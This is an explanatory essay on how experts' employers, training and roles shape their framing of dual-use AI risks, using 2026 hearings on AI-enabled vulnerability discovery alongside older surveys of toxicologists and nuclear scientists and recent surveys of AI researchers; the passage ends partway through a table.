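# How experts' employers and careers shape their framing of dual-use AI risks, and how to correct for it

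## What a vantage point is and why it matters when experts give advice

Dual-use AI risk is the risk that people will cause serious harm with an AI capability that also has legitimate uses, such as finding software flaws or advising on biology. For example, a model that finds a flaw in a bank's software could help the bank fix it or help a thief exploit it, depending on who sees the result first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classifies such cases as misuse, one of three categories of risk, along with malfunctions and the wider effects of spreading AI through society and the economy.

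Few legislators or managers can judge the risks of dual-use AI on their own, so they ask experts, who work for AI companies, universities, government security agencies and advocacy groups. An expert's vantage point is what they can see, what they are rewarded for and what they are free to say, given their employer, role and training.

A US House subcommittee hearing on AI and cybersecurity, held on 4 June 2026, gives examples of each. Joyce (2026), in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, reported that criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw for which no fix exists yet. Joyce runs Google's threat intelligence group, which found the case, and few people outside such a group could have found it. To counter faster attackers, she proposed a four-step defence that relies partly on CodeMender, a Google product. In the transcript published in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity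 and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), another witness, Chris Meserole, declined to advocate particular policies. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that six large AI companies support, and wants it to be a trusted channel for information from industry.

None of this shows that either witness was wrong. The evidence on how much a vantage point changes experts' conclusions is mixed. Employer and field predict some judgments in some disciplines, but recent forecasts about AI differ little between professional groups.

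### Frame, estimate and policy preference

Part of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish between a frame, an estimate and a policy preference, which an adviser may give all at once.

A frame is the choice of which harm, actor, comparison and remedy a description puts first. The idea comes from communication research. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", and that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. The standard demonstration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When they were described in terms of deaths, only 22%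 chose the certain option, in which 400 people would die. Both versions offered the same outcomes at the same odds.

Entman also cites a survey that is closer to expert advice, which seldom comes in such neat pairs. Most of the public supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. A lawyer could have written the first question in good faith, and an epidemiologist the second.

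An estimate is a stated probability or size for a defined event, and it depends heavily on the definition. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts how likely AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks were to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if current practice continued. The average answer was 21%. Earlier forecasting tournaments gave estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for catastrophe by the same year. These estimates disagree less than they appear to, because the definitions of catastrophe differed. The 2026 study counted more than a million deaths or $100 billion of losses as catastrophic, while one of the tournaments set the threshold at 800 million deaths.

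Officials often give estimates in words rather than numbers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, judged that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws. Experts can also differ on an estimate because they read the evidence differently. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) traces many disputes to different views of what models can do and how those abilities translate into risk.

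A policy preference is a view about what someone should do, and it does not follow from a frame or an estimate alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns that listing a risk in its chapter on risks does not imply that the risk is likely or severe, or that it calls for policy action.

Advisers can frame a problem differently and still recommend the same fix. At the June hearing, Jack Cable, who runs a company that sells security for AI-written code, framed the problem as a flood of new flaws. Matthew Guariglia, speaking for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, put government surveillance first (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, 2026). Both recommended moving critical software to memory-safe programming languages, which rule out a large class of bugs.

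Experts also disagreed about whether AI models that find software flaws threaten national security. Manthorpe (2026), in *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*, reported that Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, did not consider AI a national security threat at present, because new models were exposing more flaws without inventing new kinds of attack. IAPS, a policy institute, urged governments in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* to treat the same generation of models as a national security risk, citing how fast their capabilities were growing. Both wanted urgent action, but Horne compared the models with older attacks, while the institute compared them with earlier models.

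Company and university researchers who give the same probability for an event may therefore still describe the danger differently or ask for different laws. Their backgrounds could affect the probability they give, how they describe the danger, or the law they want, without affecting the other two.

### One model, five descriptions

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an AI model finds 1,000 real flaws in a month in free software that banks, hospitals and power companies depend on. Volunteers maintain most of that software and can fix 100 flaws in the same month. The developer has not published the model's false alarm rate, and competitors will have similar models within a year. A minister asks five people what the model means for the country.

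| Adviser (illustrative) | Harm put first | Actor | Comparison | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Attackers strike before fixes arrive | Criminals with a rival's unguarded model | Human flaw-hunters | Release to defenders first |
| University security researcher | Policy rests on results no outsider can check | The company that holds the data | Other tools on the same code | Independent audits and research access |
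| Intelligence official | Sabotage of power and water systems | Hostile states | Last year's threat | Early government access, faster patching |
| Open-source maintainer | Exhausted volunteers miss a grave flaw | Firms that use the software and pay nothing | Last year's inbox | Money for staff |
| Civil-liberties lawyer | Secret searches of private data | The country's own agencies | The days when spying took many people | Prompt disclosure and court oversight |

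All five descriptions can be true at once. At the end of the month, 900 flaws remain open because the volunteers ran out of time, and a criminal, a foreign service or the minister's own agencies could use any of them. The minister has only the developer's word for the figure of 1,000.

The advisers' remedies are harder to reconcile than their descriptions. Early government access helps the official defend the power grid, but it also gives the agencies knowledge of unfixed flaws, which worries the lawyer. Promptly disclosing every flaw would satisfy the lawyer but overwhelm the maintainer. So even after accepting every description, the minister still has to choose among the remedies, and learning which adviser is "right" will not settle that choice.

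People in much the same positions described a real model in 2026. In April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and that verifying and patching them was now the bottleneck. Its remedies were a head start for defenders and shorter patch cycles.

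In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie noted that Anthropic had not given the false-alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output. They objected that one company was deciding whose systems got protection first, and asked for independent audits and funded access for academics. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, a file-transfer tool installed on billions of devices, wrote about the workload. Security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), and Stenberg wanted the companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers. Guariglia worried about agencies that keep the flaws they find for espionage, as the US National Security Agency did with an exploit called EternalBlue, which hostile actors later obtained and used.

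These accounts mostly support one another, and the developer's figures back up the maintainer's complaint. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, quoted in Openwall (2026), showed that by 22 May the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 that had been patched, about 6%. Anthropic attributed part of the gap to the short time since disclosure and to fixes it had probably missed. It also acknowledged that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

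The accounts do conflict on one estimate, which is how much better Mythos is than other models at finding flaws. Stenberg received a Mythos scan of curl that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one, of low severity, and he concluded on daniel.haxx.se that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing". Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* rejects the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic, by contrast, cited Mozilla, which had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version.

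The two results are hard to compare. Other AI tools had already prompted two to three hundred fixes in curl, which left fewer easy bugs for Mythos, and Stenberg acknowledged that the model might do better elsewhere. Running several models on the same untouched code would largely settle the matter, which examining the speakers' employers cannot do.

### When a frame misleads

Every description of a risk has a frame, because nobody can emphasise everything. Differences between frames are a useful division of labour when each adviser reports what their position lets them see and the decision-maker knows that each account is partial. Stenberg knows how long it takes to verify a report, and Joyce knows what intruders did last month. Asking either for a balanced overview would probably lose some of what makes their testimony useful.

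An adviser's framing becomes a problem when it settles the decision-maker's question without anyone saying so. Entman describes the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, when news coverage focused on two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war soon, or sanctions with war probably later. The two camps argued fiercely, but negotiation barely came up because political leaders on both sides had tacitly left it out.

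The same can happen with a model like Mythos. Suppose a legislator asks who should decide on access to it, and a company answers with a careful plan for choosing trusted partners. Every sentence in the plan may be accurate, but it is based on the assumption that the company decides. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* disputes that assumption. The campaign group objects to control by the developer. It objects equally to the US government's order to keep foreign nationals from using a related model, issued three days after Anthropic released that model in June.

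Decision-makers can test whether an adviser's framing has ruled out an answer without argument. Before hearing the advice, they write down the question and the answers that are open. Afterwards, they check whether each answer is still available under the adviser's description. If one is not and the adviser gave a reason, others can contest that reason. If the adviser gave no reason, the framing alone ruled the answer out. The test does not depend on motive, so a sincere expert with nothing to gain can fail it, and an expert with shares in the company can pass.

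The other mistake is to take most of the advice from one group, because a harm that group does not see may then never come up. *The AI Security Landscape* (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026) lists four witnesses for the June hearing: Joyce of Google, Meserole of the industry-supported forum, Cable of the security start-up and Guariglia of the digital-rights group. Three came from companies or a body that companies fund. None represented a university, an open-source project or an intelligence agency.

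Panelists' current employers give only a rough picture of a panel, though. Joyce is an Air Force Reserve officer with long experience in intelligence, and Cable had worked on secure software design at the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. Cable told the subcommittee that open-source software would be hit hardest, and a maintainer could have added how many hours of work that would mean.

### How researchers collect expert judgment

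A hearing shows what a few chosen people said, so to find out whether groups differ, researchers put the same questions to many experts. The simplest method is a survey, in which each person answers once, alone. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and grouped them by role as safety researchers, academics or industry professionals, so that readers can compare their answers.

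Expert elicitation is a more structured way to obtain judgments, usually as probabilities. One form is the Delphi study, in which experts give ratings and reasons, read one another's anonymous answers, and may then revise their own in further rounds. Anonymity makes experts less likely to defer to rank, and the repeated rounds resolve disagreements that arise only because people understood a term differently. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds with 272 experts on 24 AI risks. They reported only aggregate answers, which do not show whether company, university and government experts answered differently.

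The same study shows that experts' severity estimates can differ from their concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the risks that most concerned the panel and twentieth by severity. The comparison is imperfect, since experts scored severity only for risks within their expertise but could choose any risk as a top concern. The way a questionnaire frames a risk can also affect the answers. The researchers asked about the welfare of AI systems using a severity scale that did not include harm to an AI, and several experts said their scores reflected confusion about the question more than a judgment about the risk.

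Some studies add superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions. They usually know less about the subject than specialists and have less of their careers invested in it, which makes them a useful comparison group. But their record comes from questions already resolved, and it may carry over poorly to events without precedent.

Anyone who must act on expert advice about dual-use AI has to decide how much an adviser's background matters, and what to do about it when choosing experts, questioning them and combining their answers. The second question remains even if the difference between groups is small. Company and university experts might agree to within a percentage point on the chance of a major cyberattack, but a panel drawn entirely from either group could still forget to ask who will fix the software.

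## Finding out why an expert's background goes with a view

Toxicologists test chemicals on animals and then have to decide what a tumour in a rat means for people. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) asked members of the US Society of Toxicology whether they agreed that if a study shows a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, a Canadian follow-up by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, reports that only 22% of those US members working in industry agreed, compared with 48.9% of academics and 52.7% of government employees.

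Those figures show that employer and opinion go together in this field, but they don't show a regulator whom to believe. Company toxicologists may have seen human data that academics have not. They may also have persuaded themselves of a convenient conclusion. A group effect is the average difference between one professional group's answers and the other groups' answers to the same question. It has at least five possible causes: private knowledge, disciplinary training, selection, motivational bias and the duties of a role. How to treat the adviser depends on the cause. Recent AI forecasts show only small group effects, so the best evidence on causes comes from older disputes about chemicals, radiation and drugs.

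### Five explanations for one gap

People inside an organisation see things that others do not, as Joyce's team at Google did with the AI-developed exploit. If this private knowledge explains why insiders and outsiders disagree, they should disagree most about matters that only insiders can observe, and less once outsiders see the same material. One can test this by showing outsiders the material, in confidence if necessary, and asking for their views again. If the outsiders move towards the insiders' view, the insiders' view deserves extra weight on that matter, but not on others.

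The test can fail because the insider chooses what to show, or because documents cannot convey some of what the insider knows. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, with Graham Spinardi, interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. MacKenzie (1996) argues in *Knowing Machines* that bomb design depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and cannot fully write down. An outsider who reads the file and does not change their mind may have missed something that the insider could not put in it.

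Disciplinary training teaches people which assumptions to make when they lack data. If training explains a gap between experts' views, their answers should vary by field, not by employer. A microbiologist at an AI company would agree more with a university microbiologist than with a programmer at the same company. To check this, researchers need a sample with enough people in each combination of field and employer. An adviser's training is a reason to ask which assumption the answer depends on and to hear from another field that makes a different one, but not a reason to discount the adviser.

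A selection effect arises when people with certain views are more likely to join a group, stay in it or answer surveys of its members. The direction of the effect is not always obvious. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous might avoid working for an AI company, or might join one to make its models safer. If selection explains the whole gap between two groups' views, the gap exists on the first day at work and does not widen with years of service. An adviser who held a view before taking the job did not get it from the employer, so selection is no reason to discount the adviser's argument. It does make the number of people who agree weaker evidence. If a company mostly hires people who already think its product is safe, agreement among 500 employees reflects its hiring as well as the product.

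Motivational bias is a distortion of judgment or reporting caused by what the expert stands to gain or lose, so it should change when the stake changes. A biased company scientist would judge the employer's model more favourably than a rival's model with the same test results. The cleanest test changes the incentive and keeps the evidence fixed. Anonymous answers are only a partial test, because anonymity removes the penalty for candour but not any convenient belief that the expert sincerely holds. Where the bias is present, the decision-maker should move the estimate towards that of equally informed people who lack the stake, but no further, because a developer's claim that a model is safe is not evidence that it is dangerous.

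Two advisers with the same beliefs can give different advice because their roles carry different duties. The public blames a security official for an attack the official failed to prevent, while investors blame a developer for a product that never shipped. Suppose that delaying a model's release would prevent an attack that otherwise has probability *p*. If the adviser would lose *C* from the delay and *L* from the attack, the adviser does better by recommending delay when *pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C/L*.

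In an invented case, an official and a developer would each lose 50 units in the attack. The official would lose 1 unit from a delay and the developer 10, so the official favours delay when the probability of the attack exceeds 2%, and the developer only when it exceeds 20%. If both put it at 5%, they give opposite advice though they agree about the risk. Asking separately for the estimate and the recommendation exposes this. A change of job can also expose it, as with former officials who changed position on cryptography. The decision-maker can give both estimates full weight, but should work out the recommendation again using the public's losses.

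These explanations can all be true of the same person. A company may hire optimists, show them reassuring data and pay them in shares.

### What surveys of scientists found

*The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks* (Lynn, 1986) tested whether experts' employers and politics correlate with their scientific assumptions. It was prompted by a dispute over rules for identifying carcinogens, proposed in the late 1970s by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. Lynn interviewed 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists (specialists who measure and control workplace hazards) in New York, Cincinnati and North Carolina.

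One disputed assumption was that carcinogens have a threshold, a dose below which they do no harm. Regulators who accept this assumption can permit some exposure. The scientists had to rely on judgment, because even after the interviews a National Academy of Sciences committee found no conclusive biological evidence for or against thresholds. The table gives Lynn's results alongside those from the toxicology surveys.

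| Statement | Sample | Industry | University | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinogens have a threshold | US occupational health | 80% | 61% | 37% |
| A substance that causes tumours in animals should count as a human carcinogen | US occupational health | 27% | 52% | 69% |
| If a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will in humans | US toxicologists | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
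| The same statement | Canadian toxicologists | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's | Canadian toxicologists | 68.2% | 71.7% | 68.4% |

The employer gap in Lynn's sample remained after controlling for age, region, religion and father's education. However, Lynn drew industry physicians from a professional association's membership list, while heads of agencies and university departments suggested the government and academic physicians. Those heads may have thought first of colleagues who shared their institution's prevailing view.

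Respondents' scientific views also correlated with their politics. Among the 75 respondents in Lynn's comparison of votes, 63% of those who believed in thresholds had voted for Ronald Reagan in 1980, against about 30% of those who did not. Selection could explain this, since many people form political loyalties before they specialise in occupational medicine, but so could influence, if years in a company make people more conservative.

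The industry scientists' views did not always match their employers' financial interests. Very few wanted environmental regulation weakened, and 89% supported reducing cancer risks even if prices rose. Views also differed among scientists with the same kind of employer, with older academics believing in thresholds more often than younger ones. Lynn suggested that the older academics may have found the rules of the 1970s overprotective because they had entered the field when exposures were much higher.

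In Canada, Slovic and colleagues mailed their questionnaire to all 490 members of the national toxicology society in 1993, and 150 replied. Views on animal cancer studies again differed by employer, but less than in the American survey. No group had more than 60 people, so the 16-point difference between industry and academic toxicologists has a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The Canadian result therefore adds only a little to the American evidence.

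In the last two rows of the table, Canadian toxicologists in all three sectors gave nearly the same answer about animal tests in general. When the statement specified a finding of cancer, agreement fell by 26 points in industry and by 12 or 13 points elsewhere. The American survey of 170 toxicologists had a similar pattern. In a shorter account of it, also in *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic report that industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than others in animal tests generally, but tended to be less confident once a test had found cancer.

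A general distrust of animal tests, acquired in training, would have lowered both answers. Doubt that grows when the result is unwelcome looks more like motivational bias, but private knowledge could also produce it. The Canadian industry toxicologists had more experience with human subjects and product testing, and may have known of chemicals that cause tumours in rats but not in people. Academics did more research and less risk assessment. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the employer effect was real but that their survey could not establish its cause.

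Training and employment are easier to separate when one survey covers many fields and many employers. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about environmental risks, particularly nuclear waste. Life scientists saw greater risks from nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Independently of field, scientists in universities or in state and local government saw greater risks than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories. Training therefore explains only part of the pattern. The differences were statistically significant, but in a sample this large even small differences can be.

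Federal employees in that survey agreed with the consultants, whereas government scientists were the most cautious of Lynn's three groups. Government employment is too broad a category to predict much, because the federal government ran nuclear laboratories as well as agencies that protected workers, and it now runs both intelligence services and consumer regulators. An adviser's perspective depends more on the agency's purpose than on who funds it.

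Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, separated scientists' estimates from their recommendations. They compared 872 scientists and engineers at four US national laboratories with 865 in the Action Network of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group long involved in nuclear disputes. All had a master's degree or a doctorate. Respondents chose the most likely relationship between low doses of radiation and cancer from three options:

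- a threshold model, with minimal effects below some dose;
- a linear model, with risk proportional to dose;
- a supralinear model, with disproportionately large effects at low doses.

They then chose the model that safety rules should assume.

Among the laboratory staff, 70.2% thought the threshold model most likely, compared with 47.7% of the advocacy group's members. But similar shares of the two groups, 53.1% and 50.2%, allowed for error by choosing a more cautious model for safety rules than the one they believed. Fewer than 1% of either group chose a less cautious one. If different duties had caused the whole dispute, the groups would have agreed on the science and differed over the rules. The comparison is slightly rough because anyone who believed the supralinear model had no more cautious option. Respondents were also answering a questionnaire and would not be blamed for an accident.

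It is still unclear why the estimates differ. People choose to join an advocacy group, so some selection is almost certain. The respondents' training also differed, as 47% of those from the laboratory were engineers and 29% of those from the advocacy group were life scientists. Barke and colleagues list selection, peer influence and perhaps organisational interests as likely causes, but do not separate their effects.

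A group effect also can't show which group is wrong. The threshold model was the most common answer in both groups, but a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded in 2005 that the evidence had strengthened the case for the linear model. If the committee was right, many of the advocacy group's members were not cautious enough, even though they were more cautious as a group than the laboratory staff.

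Values seem to matter most when there is little evidence. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999) argues that worldviews influence scientists' judgments of risk particularly at the limits of their expertise, and Lynn drew a similar conclusion from the dispute over thresholds. If the same holds for dual-use AI, experts from different backgrounds should disagree more about the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe than about how many software flaws a model found last month.

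### What sponsorship does to published research

Medicine has the most evidence on how money relates to researchers' conclusions, partly because most clinical trial reports declare who funded them. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined results from 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

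Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

A company knows its own products and may pay for trials only of those likely to succeed, which could innocently explain favorable results. But this selection would not explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83). If a drug is good, its trial should produce good results and a conclusion that matches them.

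Comparing studies of the same drug is a better check on the innocent explanation, because a gap between them cannot come from one drug being better. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* examined meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier trials. It found that 40% of those with industry support recommended the experimental drug without reservation, against 22% of the others, a difference that could have been due to chance. In an earlier study, the same researchers matched meta-analyses closely by drug and disease and found a statistically significant difference.

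Poor laboratory practice does not explain the gap either. The Cochrane review found no difference on most of the standard checks for bias, and sponsored studies did better on blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who received the treatment. The review attributes the gap to an industry bias that those checks don't detect, so a reader who only asked whether an experiment followed the rules would also miss it.

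The size of the effect varies by field. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counted 11 studies of sponsorship in surgery, five of which found an association. In nutrition the association looks stronger. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies funded entirely by industry reported an unfavourable outcome, while 7 of the other 19 did.

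These figures describe publications, which a sponsor can influence by choosing what to test, what to compare it with and what to publish. The literature can therefore be slanted even if scientists report each result honestly. The figures do not measure how far off an individual company expert's private judgment is, so 1.27 is not a suitable correction for an AI developer's estimate.

### The certainty trough

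Experts also differ in how close they are to the work behind a claim. MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, proposed that uncertainty about a technology varies with this distance. The people who produce the knowledge are fairly uncertain about it. Those who are committed to the institution but rely on the knowledge secondhand are the most certain. Those who feel alienated from the institution, or back a rival technology, are the most uncertain. The trough is the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the producers.

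The idea of a certainty trough came from MacKenzie's history of nuclear missile guidance. The blog post *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007) recounts the case. People who worked on the missiles' accuracy figures were often less sure of them than people who used them. The loudest doubts came from supporters of bomber aircraft such as Barry Goldwater, who attacked the missiles' reliability in the 1964 presidential campaign. Users probably doubt a figure less than its producers do because they don't see the judgment calls behind it.

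MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* contains similar cases. It reports that many nuclear weapons designers dread having to certify weapons by computer simulation without test explosions. It also argues that designers of safety-critical computer systems have generally thought computers dangerous and so added backups, whereas pilots may come to trust automated equipment too much after it has worked flawlessly for thousands of hours.

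The evidence is still a set of case studies and a schematic curve, and nobody in these cases measured certainty and distance on a common scale. The curve's horizontal axis is a particular problem because, as the blog post objects, it mixes closeness to the work with politics. Goldwater was far removed from the missile laboratories, but he also wanted bombers, and distance alone would not have made him a critic.

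Producers can also be overconfident. For *Seductive Simulations?*, Lahsen (2005) interviewed and observed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them. Modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting their own models' shortcomings. It was also hard to tell who counted as a producer, since climate models draw on work at many sites. The toxicology surveys raise the same difficulty. Industry toxicologists doubted animal cancer studies, as people with direct experience of the tests might, but they also saw chemicals as more benign than academics and officials did, so whether they fit the trough depends on which belief is measured.

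For advice on AI, the trough is more useful for suggesting what to check than as a rule. An official who repeats a developer's figure for the number of flaws a model found may sound surer of it than the engineers who ran the scan, but that confidence adds no evidence for the figure. Doubters need the same scrutiny. Stenberg was sceptical about Mythos, but he was close to the question because his team had checked the model's findings on curl.

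### Separating selection from influence

The surveys on carcinogens, nuclear waste and radiation were cross-sectional, meaning they compared different people at one time. Such a survey can show that employer and opinion are associated, but even with a perfect sample it cannot show whether the job changed the opinion.

Suppose a company and a government agency each hire 100 people from a group of 200 graduates, half of whom believe that carcinogens have a threshold. In a case of pure selection, the company hires 80 believers and 20 doubters, the agency hires the rest, and nobody ever changes their mind. In a case of pure influence, each employer hires 50 believers and 50 doubters, and over ten years 30 doubters at the company become believers and 30 believers at the agency become doubters. In both cases, a survey in the tenth year would find that 80% of company staff and 20% of agency staff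 believe in thresholds.

Statistical controls solve only part of the problem. Lynn could adjust for age and religion because a job does not change a person's age and rarely changes their religion. Politics is harder to adjust for. If conservatives choose industry, a researcher should adjust for politics to remove selection, but if industry makes people conservative, the same adjustment removes part of the influence the researcher wanted to measure.

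Asking the same people before and after they take the job would distinguish the two versions. The share of them who believe in thresholds would stay at 80% under selection and rise from 50% to 80% under influence. A real study would also need to follow similar people who did not join, because new evidence can change the views of both groups. Subtracting their change from the joiners' change removes that common shift. The researchers must also keep questioning people who leave, because if doubters resign, the share of believers at the company will rise even if nobody changes their mind.

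Following people over time can still mislead, because someone whose views are already shifting may take a job that suits the new ones, and the job will then seem to have caused the rest of the shift. Random assignment avoids this problem. Researchers could give the same test results on an AI model to a few hundred outside experts, telling a random half that a developer is paying for their opinion and the other half that a regulator is. Training, prior views and knowledge would be about equal in the two halves, so a difference in their estimates beyond chance would come from who they were told was paying. Research on sponsorship lacks this random assignment. As *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains, researchers often treat industry funding as if it were a medical intervention, but nobody allocated the funding at random.

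An experiment that pays experts a single fee would probably understate the effect of a career. The fee is a weaker incentive than ten years of salary, shares and friendships, and the experiment doesn't measure the effect of what an expert learns on the job. Studies that follow experts over time capture more of that experience but are worse at isolating what causes their views, so a convincing answer would need both kinds of study.

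A minister with one adviser and one afternoon can't do either of these, but can look up what the adviser wrote before joining their current employer. If the adviser held the same view then, the employer probably did not create it. If the view has changed, the minister can ask what evidence changed it and whether anyone outside the company can see it.

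## Checking how far employer and field predict the views of AI researchers

American toxicologists in industry and government were about 30 points apart on what cancer in an animal means for people. The largest employer gap in comparable surveys of AI researchers is 21 points, on trust in AI companies. On several questions about risk, researchers in firms and universities gave nearly the same answers. Researchers' views often differed more by gender, beliefs about where the technology is heading, and familiarity with safety research than by employer.

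### Firms and universities

The largest of these surveys, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), comes from University College London (UCL). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and offered no payment. Of those invited, 7,595 started the questionnaire, 5,318 finished it and 4,260 gave usable answers. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started, but the analysis includes only 4.3% of those invited.

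Universities and research organisations employed 77% of the respondents, and the other 23% worked in industry or the public sector. A quarter of those who named a country worked in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China. The questionnaire was in English only.

Researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. In firms, 7% of researchers named hype and 9% named jobs, compared with 4% and 7% in universities. Almost nobody in a firm named the environment, but only 2% of university researchers did. About 50 answers named the environment, so researchers outside universities would have given about a dozen of them if they had named it in proportion to their numbers.

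The hype result is hard to interpret because a company researcher who worries about hype may think either that companies oversell the technology or that critics exaggerate its dangers. One respondent in the hype category complained about both people who overhype AI and people who see it as evil.

On other questions the sectors barely differed. Similar shares thought that most people do not understand AI's potential risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers wanted AI companies to get creators' explicit permission before training models on their text or images. Such a rule would cost AI developers a lot of money, so the gap should have been wide if researchers simply took their employers' side. The test is imperfect because "industry" includes firms that only use AI. Karanam, the main coder of the written answers,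 adds in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share most worried about existential risk was about 3% in both academia and industry.

In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) at the Pew Research Center found wider gaps in the United States. They surveyed 1,013 people who had published or presented at any of 21 AI conferences. Universities employed 66% of them and companies 21%. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of company experts. The gap was smaller for government, as 56% of university experts and 48% of company experts had little or no confidence that it would regulate AI effectively. Company experts were somewhat more likely to expect AI to benefit the country (63% against 55%) and less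 likely to want more control over the use of AI in their own lives (50% against 61%).

With roughly 210 company experts and 670 university experts, chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps of about 8 points or more. The gap on companies' responsibility is far larger, but the gap on national benefit is borderline.

The gap was widest on the question where company experts were, in effect, judging their own employers and competitors. Private knowledge, motivational bias and selection could each have produced it. Whatever the cause, the pattern suggests that an adviser's employer matters more when a minister asks whether companies can police themselves than when the minister asks whether AI will do more good than harm.

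Many researchers also hold mixed views, which a comparison of averages hides. In *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts* (2025), Bao, Calice and Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists (8% response rate) and grouped them by the risks and benefits they perceived. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 28.8% were ambiguous, 20.6% positive, 9.5% sceptical and 0.2% indifferent. An adviser from the largest group could honestly open a briefing with either the dangers or the benefits.

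### Gender, beliefs about AGI and familiarity with safety research

A gap of a few percentage points means more when an answer is rare than when it is common, so an odds ratio gives a fairer comparison. The odds of an answer are the share of people who gave it divided by the share who did not. The odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. In the UCL survey, 7% of respondents in firms and 4% in universities named hype, so the odds ratio is (7/93) ÷ (4/96), or about 1.8.

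The table applies this to some of the main results. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a contested term for AI that performs at least as well as people at most tasks. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors.

| Survey | Answer | Groups compared | Shares | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | Little or no confidence in companies | University / company | 60% / 39% | 2.3 |
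| McClain and colleagues | AI will be good for the US | Company / university | 63% / 55% | 1.4 |
| McClain and colleagues | AI will be good for the US | Men / women | 63% / 36% | 3.0 |
| McClain and colleagues | More excited than concerned | Company / university | 54% / 45% | 1.4 |
| McClain and colleagues | More excited than concerned | Men / women | 53% / 30% | 2.6 |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Most worried about hype | Firm / university | 7% / 4% | 1.8 |
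| O’Donovan and colleagues | Most worried about hype | AGI not inevitable / inevitable | 10% / 2% | 5.4 |
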